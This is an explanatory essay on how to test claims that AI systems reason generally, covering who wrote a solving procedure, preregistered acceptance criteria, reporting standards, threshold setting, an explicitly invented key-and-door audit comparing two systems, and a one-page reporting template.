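Suppose Astra's maze solver were identical, line for line, to one that a programmer had put in the harness. The two programs would get the same score and respond the same way to every perturbation. Even someone who understood the code completely could not tell them apart. But the code would be evidence of what Astra could work out only if Astra had written it. Otherwise, it would be evidence of what the programmer understood.

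Testers should therefore ask who wrote the procedure, when, and from what information.

| Procedure | Who wrote it | When | From what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key-and-door script | A programmer | Before the test | The rules of the game |
| AlexNot's program for a puzzle | AlexNot's search, using parts that people wrote | After seeing the puzzle | The examples, and people's knowledge of ARC |
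| The manuals that Gemini 3.7 Flash used on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 | Before Gemini played | GPT-5.6's experience of the same games |
| GLM-5.3's program for Dorado | GLM-5.3, with a human program available | During the contest | Rules, replays and rankings |
| Astra's solver for tu93 | Astra | During play | What happened in the game, and its training |

Knowing that an AI system wrote the procedure isn't enough to show general reasoning, because the manuals gave Gemini as much of a ready-made solution as a human script would have.

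The table also shows how a system that can reason may produce a program that cannot. GLM-5.3's Dorado program would be useless in any other game. If the rules of Dorado changed, GLM-5.3 could revise the program, but the program could not revise itself. Testers can measure this difference by changing a rule, running the old program unchanged, and then letting the system revise it. The old program's score is the baseline, and any improvement on it is evidence about the system.

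To find out which procedure the system uses, testers need dated copies of every file, including those in the harness at the start. They should also save the first version the system writes. If that version handles patrols before any have appeared in the game, the system must have got the idea from somewhere else.

### The influence of earlier programs

However, a model may write a program during the test without working much of it out. Public code contains many maze solvers, and Astra may have needed only to recall one. In that case, people wrote an important part of the procedure years before the test, so the date on the file is misleading. Training on similar games, if it took place, would have a similar effect.

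New games do not entirely avoid the problem. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 games designed to differ from the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3. Several were still versions of well-known puzzles, whose published solutions a model may have seen.

The question of when a system wrote its procedure often has no single answer, as the objection shows. The question is still useful, since human programmers also reuse standard methods. A tester can divide a program into the parts that resemble public code and the parts that are specific to the task. Suppose 200 lines of a 300-line solver are an ordinary route search, and the other 100 describe how the guards in this game move and fight. The route search shows little more than that the model chose a suitable method. The guard code is better evidence, because the model had to get those details from the game.

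Even those lines could come from a familiar template, such as one for guards that walk back and forth. Testers can check this by making two versions of the game that look identical at the start but whose guards follow different, unusual rules. If the system writes a different and correct program for each version, it must have used what it observed. If it writes the same back-and-forth patrol both times, it is probably relying on a template.

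## Setting acceptance criteria and applying them

A system that writes correct code for two different kinds of guard has passed a demanding test only if the testers set that criterion beforehand. Otherwise, they can find a reason to accept or reject almost any result. The table turns the four claims about a match into criteria, which testers should apply separately.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that defeats it | What to fix before testing |
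|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | The 90% interval for the difference from the script lies inside the margin | The whole interval lies outside the margin | The margin and the number of levels |
| Reliable execution | On larger and reworded levels, the whole interval for the system's drop is below the allowed drop | The whole interval is above the allowed drop, and neither refusals nor length limits explain it | The allowed drop, the sizes, the new wording and the output limit |
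| Success under changed rules | The system's interval lies above a threshold that no cheap method reaches, on rules new to the system and its developers | The interval lies below the threshold, although the system could see the new rule | The rules, the examples that show them, the cheap methods and the threshold |
| Efficient learning | On unfamiliar games, the system reaches a set score with no more than an agreed multiple of the practice people need | It needs more practice, or succeeds only with games or tools that its developers prepared | The unit of practice, the multiple and the sample of people |

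If an interval crosses the margin or threshold, the claim is undecided and the testers need more levels. They should also set the maximum number of levels in advance, because adding levels until the result is favorable will eventually produce a favorable result.

A claim about new rules in general also requires testing a sample of rules, no matter how many levels each rule has. If a system passes with all five new rules tested, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its true pass rate is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%, so it might still fail with nearly half of such rules.

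For every claim, the testers should write down how many times they will run each system and how they will combine the runs. They should save a copy of the harness. They should also list the exclusions, such as levels that turn out to have no solution, and decide how to count crashes and refusals.

They also have to decide who holds the private items. Outsiders have to trust that nobody trained on the items if the developer holds them, but items held by an outside tester can leak during the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that runs tests in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such an environment could keep the items from the developer and the model from the tester. A public body could also hold the items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*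 describes a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

### What the reporting standards require

Several groups published standards for AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026. Most are voluntary, and they cover how testers plan and report a test, not what score a system needs.

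*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives the most detailed protocol, which has six phases. Testers set the goals and success criteria, choose the methods and analysis, and write a project plan. They preregister all of this by placing it in a time-stamped repository before they collect any data. They then collect the data, analyze it and write a final report. Testers may depart from the plan, but the report must explain each departure. The preregistration can stay private, which matters when publishing the plan would reveal the test.

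*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but most of it applies equally well to tests of reasoning. A report should give the number of items, the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results under alternative conditions. It should describe the human baseline or explain why there is none. It should also specify what result would have falsified its conclusion, and whether the testers preregistered that result.

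*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union that cooperates on AI testing. It tells testers to define in advance what they are measuring and to score every system's answers by the same criteria. Testers may use different prompts and settings for different systems if the aim is to measure each system's best performance. If they adjust the protocol as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes a firmer obligation, requiring model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

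In January 2026, the US agency NIST released a draft called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary.

Ordinary practice falls far short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct model scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. None of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistration, although this may partly reflect how the researchers gathered their data. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences could be chance, but a margin of ±5 points means little if scores can change that much depending on who runs the test.

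Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers disclosed the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in one pass, so the finer scores are less certain than this finding.

### Preregistering a test for a model that does not exist yet

Testers can preregister a plan after they have privately tried the system and found the settings that suit their argument. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how to prevent this by preregistering the protocol before the model comes out, when nobody can tune the protocol to it. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they preregistered the final protocol and the rules for which future models would count. They ran the confirmatory test on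 Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after that date, and used five later models to check whether the result lasted.

The same method works for tests of reasoning. Testers can develop a changed-rule test on current models, register it and apply it to the next release, as long as they keep the rules secret.

Testers can also change their plan openly. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze its plan on 3 October 2026 and kept a time-stamped list of later changes. It discloses, for example, that one set of training runs includes three from before the freeze and ten added afterwards. If testers did not preregister, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that they present their results as exploratory and disclose the configurations they tried.

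According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers report that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, though they recommend it overall. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that it also does not guarantee construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, testers could preregister 400 levels of the key-and-door game with the exit in the far corner every time, follow the plan perfectly, and still learn nothing about reasoning.

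### How to justify a threshold

There is no agreed threshold for any of the four claims. Far more people have worked on thresholds for dangerous AI systems, and experts still disagree about how to set them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what that justification should be.

Testers can still justify a threshold with reasons that other people can check. It should be higher than the score of any shortcut, including guessing, recall and the script with extra search, but not so high that most people who understand the task would fail. Testers have to choose a point between those limits, and one simple convention is to go halfway between the best shortcut's score and untrained people's score. If they publish both scores, readers who prefer another convention can apply it to the same results.

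The significance level is also a choice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The guidelines cover experiments on how AI affects people's performance, but a claim that a new system reasons is novel enough to deserve similar caution.

### An invented audit

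The systems, people and numbers in this audit are invented. In its version of the key-and-door game, each level has one red key, one blue key and an exit behind a locked door. Trying the wrong key ends the level. At the start, a few example moves show which key opens which door.

System A learned from recordings of the script, all of which showed the ordinary rule. System B is a language model whose training records contain nothing from this game. After the developers froze both systems, outside writers made 400 levels for each of five conditions. In the reversed-rule levels, red keys open blue doors and blue keys open red doors, but the levels otherwise look like the ordinary ones. The new task family is a game about moving water with valves. Each system tries each level once.

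The testers registered four criteria:

- For equal scores, the margin is ±5 points.
- For reliable execution, the allowed drop is 10 points, because nearest-neighbour recall lost 30 points in a pilot.
- For the reversed rule, the threshold is 65%, halfway between guessing (50%) and untrained people (80%).
- For the new task family, it is 40%, halfway between a simple search program (10%) and untrained people (70%).

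The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| System | Ordinary | Double size | Renamed objects | Reversed rule | New task family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 94 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| System A | 94 | 91 | 93 | 6 | 2 |
| System B | 88 | 85 | 87 | 79 | 61 |

System A matches the script because the 90% interval for their difference on ordinary levels is ±2.8 points, which is inside the margin. A also executes reliably, since its larger drop is 3 points and the interval for that drop extends only to 6.1.

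A solves only 24 of the 400 levels with the reversed rule, compared with 376 of the 400 ordinary levels. A policy that ignores the example moves can't distinguish ordinary levels from reversed ones, so it can solve at most half of the two sets combined. A solves exactly half, 400 of 800. In 371 of its 376 failures on reversed levels, it takes the key that the script would have taken.

A also makes most of the script's mistakes. Each fails 24 ordinary levels, and 18 of those levels are the same (kappa 0.73). A control network that learned from human games and also scores 94% shares only 4 failures with the script (kappa 0.11). The evidence therefore supports only the claim that A is "a learned copy of the script". A's good scores on larger and renamed levels don't change this, because the script does at least as well on them.

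System B scores 6 points below the script on ordinary levels. The interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, so B is reliably worse, though the testers can't tell whether the gap exceeds their margin. If they had asked only whether B matches the script, they would have ranked it below A.

However, B solves 668 of the 800 ordinary and reversed levels, or 83.5%, which is more than any policy could average without using the examples. Its 95% intervals are 75–83% for the reversed rule and 56–66% for the valve game, both above the threshold. Neither the script nor a copy of it can explain these scores.

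The valve game is better evidence than the swapped colours. A programmer who thought of swapping the colours could add the reversed rule to the script in one line, but would have to write a new program to play the valve game.

B's results are therefore better evidence of general reasoning than A's, despite B's lower score on the original task. But the 800 levels cover only one changed rule and one new family, so they don't show how B would do on new rules in general. The audit also doesn't show whether either system learns efficiently, because the testers did not measure how much practice people or systems needed.

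### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the testers discover that B's developers had seen the reversed rule in an early draft of the test. The 79% then no longer comes from a held-out test. In the Bayesian example at the start, an imitator would pass with probability 0.1, so a pass raised the probability of reasoning from 0.20 to 0.67. If developers who know the rule could get an imitator to pass with probability 0.7, a pass raises it only to 0.22. If the valve game was not in the draft, it still counts, and the testers can conclude that B did well on one unfamiliar game. They can't tell whether B can handle rule changes until they test it on a changed rule its developers have not seen.

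Suppose instead that the developers had seen nothing, but the testers used only 20 levels per condition. B solves 16 reversed levels and 12 valve levels, almost the same percentages as before. The exact 95% intervals are 56–94% and 36–81%, which both extend below their thresholds. A policy that guessed between the two keys would solve 16 or more reversed levels about 0.6% of the time, so B would pass at the usual 5% level but just miss the stricter 0.5% level. The verdict on B becomes "undecided, but promising".

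The same 20 levels are enough to reject A under the reversed rule. If A solves only one of them, the upper confidence limit on its success rate is 25%, far below 65%. But 20 levels are too few to show that A matches the script on ordinary levels, because the margin of error there grows to about ±11 points.

With so few levels, it also matters whether the score describes only those levels or the wider set they represent. A statistical guide from NIST makes this distinction and calls accuracy on the wider set "generalized accuracy". B certainly solved 60% of the 20 valve levels, so the wide interval reflects uncertainty only about its accuracy on the wider set.

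The last variation also has 400 levels, but B's harness contains code that reads the example moves and, if the colours are swapped, relabels the keys before B sees them. B may therefore have solved only ordinary levels. The testers should remove the code and rerun the reversed levels. If B still scores about 79%, the original verdict stands. If its score falls to 8%, the programmer who wrote the code deserves the credit. They can also give the script the same code. If the script's score rises from 0% to 94%, the code is enough to explain a pass.

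If B had written the relabelling code itself after seeing the examples, the code would count in B's favour.

### What each mistake costs

Testers can overestimate or underestimate AI progress, and Kelly and colleagues list the consequences of each error. Overestimating it can damage trust and lead people to deploy systems hastily or rely on them too much. Underestimating it can cause complacency, too little investment in safety and missed benefits.

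In the audit, a company that bought A as a reasoning system would find that it failed 94% of levels when the rule was reversed. A company that rejected B for losing to the script could also be wrong. If a share *q* of the company's levels use the reversed rule, the script solves 94(1 − *q*)% and B solves [88(1 − *q*) + 79*q*]%, so B does better once *q* is above about 7%.

The costs also determine how sure the testers should be before they announce anything. Let *F* be the cost of a false announcement, *M* the cost of dismissing real progress and *p* the probability that the progress is real. Announcing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and dismissing has an expected cost of *pM*, so announcing is better when

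*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* must exceed 0.5, and a single pass that raises it from 0.20 to 0.67 is enough. If a false announcement is four times as bad as the other mistake, *p* must exceed 0.8. A second pass of the same strength would raise it to 0.94, but only if the two tests are independent. A test that reverses two colours and another that reverses two different colours would be nearly the same test.

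People will disagree about *F* and *M*. A safety team may worry most about missing a dangerous ability, and a buyer about paying for an ability the system doesn't have. They can agree on the evidence from an audit and still reach different decisions, which is a good reason to report the evidence separately from the decision.

### Changing the criteria after a pass

Suppose B clears the 65% threshold and the testers then say that a real reasoner would have scored 90%. They may be right, but they did not think so when they registered the test. If they can raise the threshold after every pass, no result could show that a system reasons. The procedure would also reject real reasoners, since one that passes each new test with probability 0.8 has only a 33% chance of passing five in a row.

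Lowering the threshold after a failure is the same mistake as raising it after a success. Even a reasonable revision, such as ARC Prize's change to its reporting rules, can raise suspicion.

Sometimes a pass does reveal a flaw in the test, such as the right key always being nearer the door in reversed levels. The testers should then report that B met the registered criterion, explain the flaw and say that they no longer accept the criterion as evidence. The corrected test needs new levels, and the script, the simple methods and people should all take it again. Otherwise, the testers would be holding B to a standard they never checked against anything else.

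Replacing a saturated test is different, because it doesn't have to change the verdict on any earlier result. The international network calls a test saturated when it no longer usefully separates the highest-scoring models. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that tasks should be in the "frontier difficulty band", so a benchmark needs harder tasks as systems improve. The replacement is legitimate if the old passes still count as evidence for the claim they were meant to support and the testers say what the new test measures that the old one did not. They should run some systems on both tests, so readers can tell whether a lower score reflects a harder test or a weaker system. Ideally, they also announce in advance the rule for retiring a test, such as "we will replace this test when three developers' systems score above 95%".

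A saturated test can still be useful for smaller systems. It may also be saturated for one claim but not another. The ordinary levels can't separate A from the script, but the reversed levels separate both from B.

### A one-page reporting template

This template combines the requirements above with two further recommendations. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports identify the auditors and describe their access to the system. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing a completed checklist with an explanation for every skipped item, and blank fields in this template should be explained in the same way. The example entries describe System B in the original audit.

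| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One claim, in a sentence that could be false | B can apply a reversed key rule that is new to it and its developers |
| Testers | Who ran and paid for the test, their access and their ties to the developer | Outside group with access to training records; no ties |
| System | Exact version, settings, attempts and computing budget | Frozen version; one attempt per level |
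| Harness | Every file present at the start, and who wrote it | General memory tool; no code for this game |
| Preparation | What the system and its developers had already seen | Nothing from this game in the training records |
| Items | Number, grouping, authors and holder | 400 reversed levels, all under one rule; the outside writers hold them |
| Baselines | Script, extra search, guessing, recall and people | Script 0%, guessing 50%, people 80% |
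| Criterion | Threshold or margin, the reason for it and the registration date | 65%, halfway between guessing and people; registered before testing |
| Defeating result | What would have counted against the claim | An interval entirely below 65% |
| Changes | Exclusions, extra runs and departures from the plan | None |
| Result | Score, interval, number of runs and cost | 79% (75–83%); one run; cost to be added |
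| Failures | Types of wrong answer, with refusals and cut-off answers counted separately | 84 failures; types to be added |
| Verdict | Supported, defeated or undecided, and how far it extends | Supported for this rule; undecided for new rules in general |
| Open doubts | Facts that would change the verdict, and any disagreement among the testers | Earlier sight of the rule, or rule-specific code in the harness |
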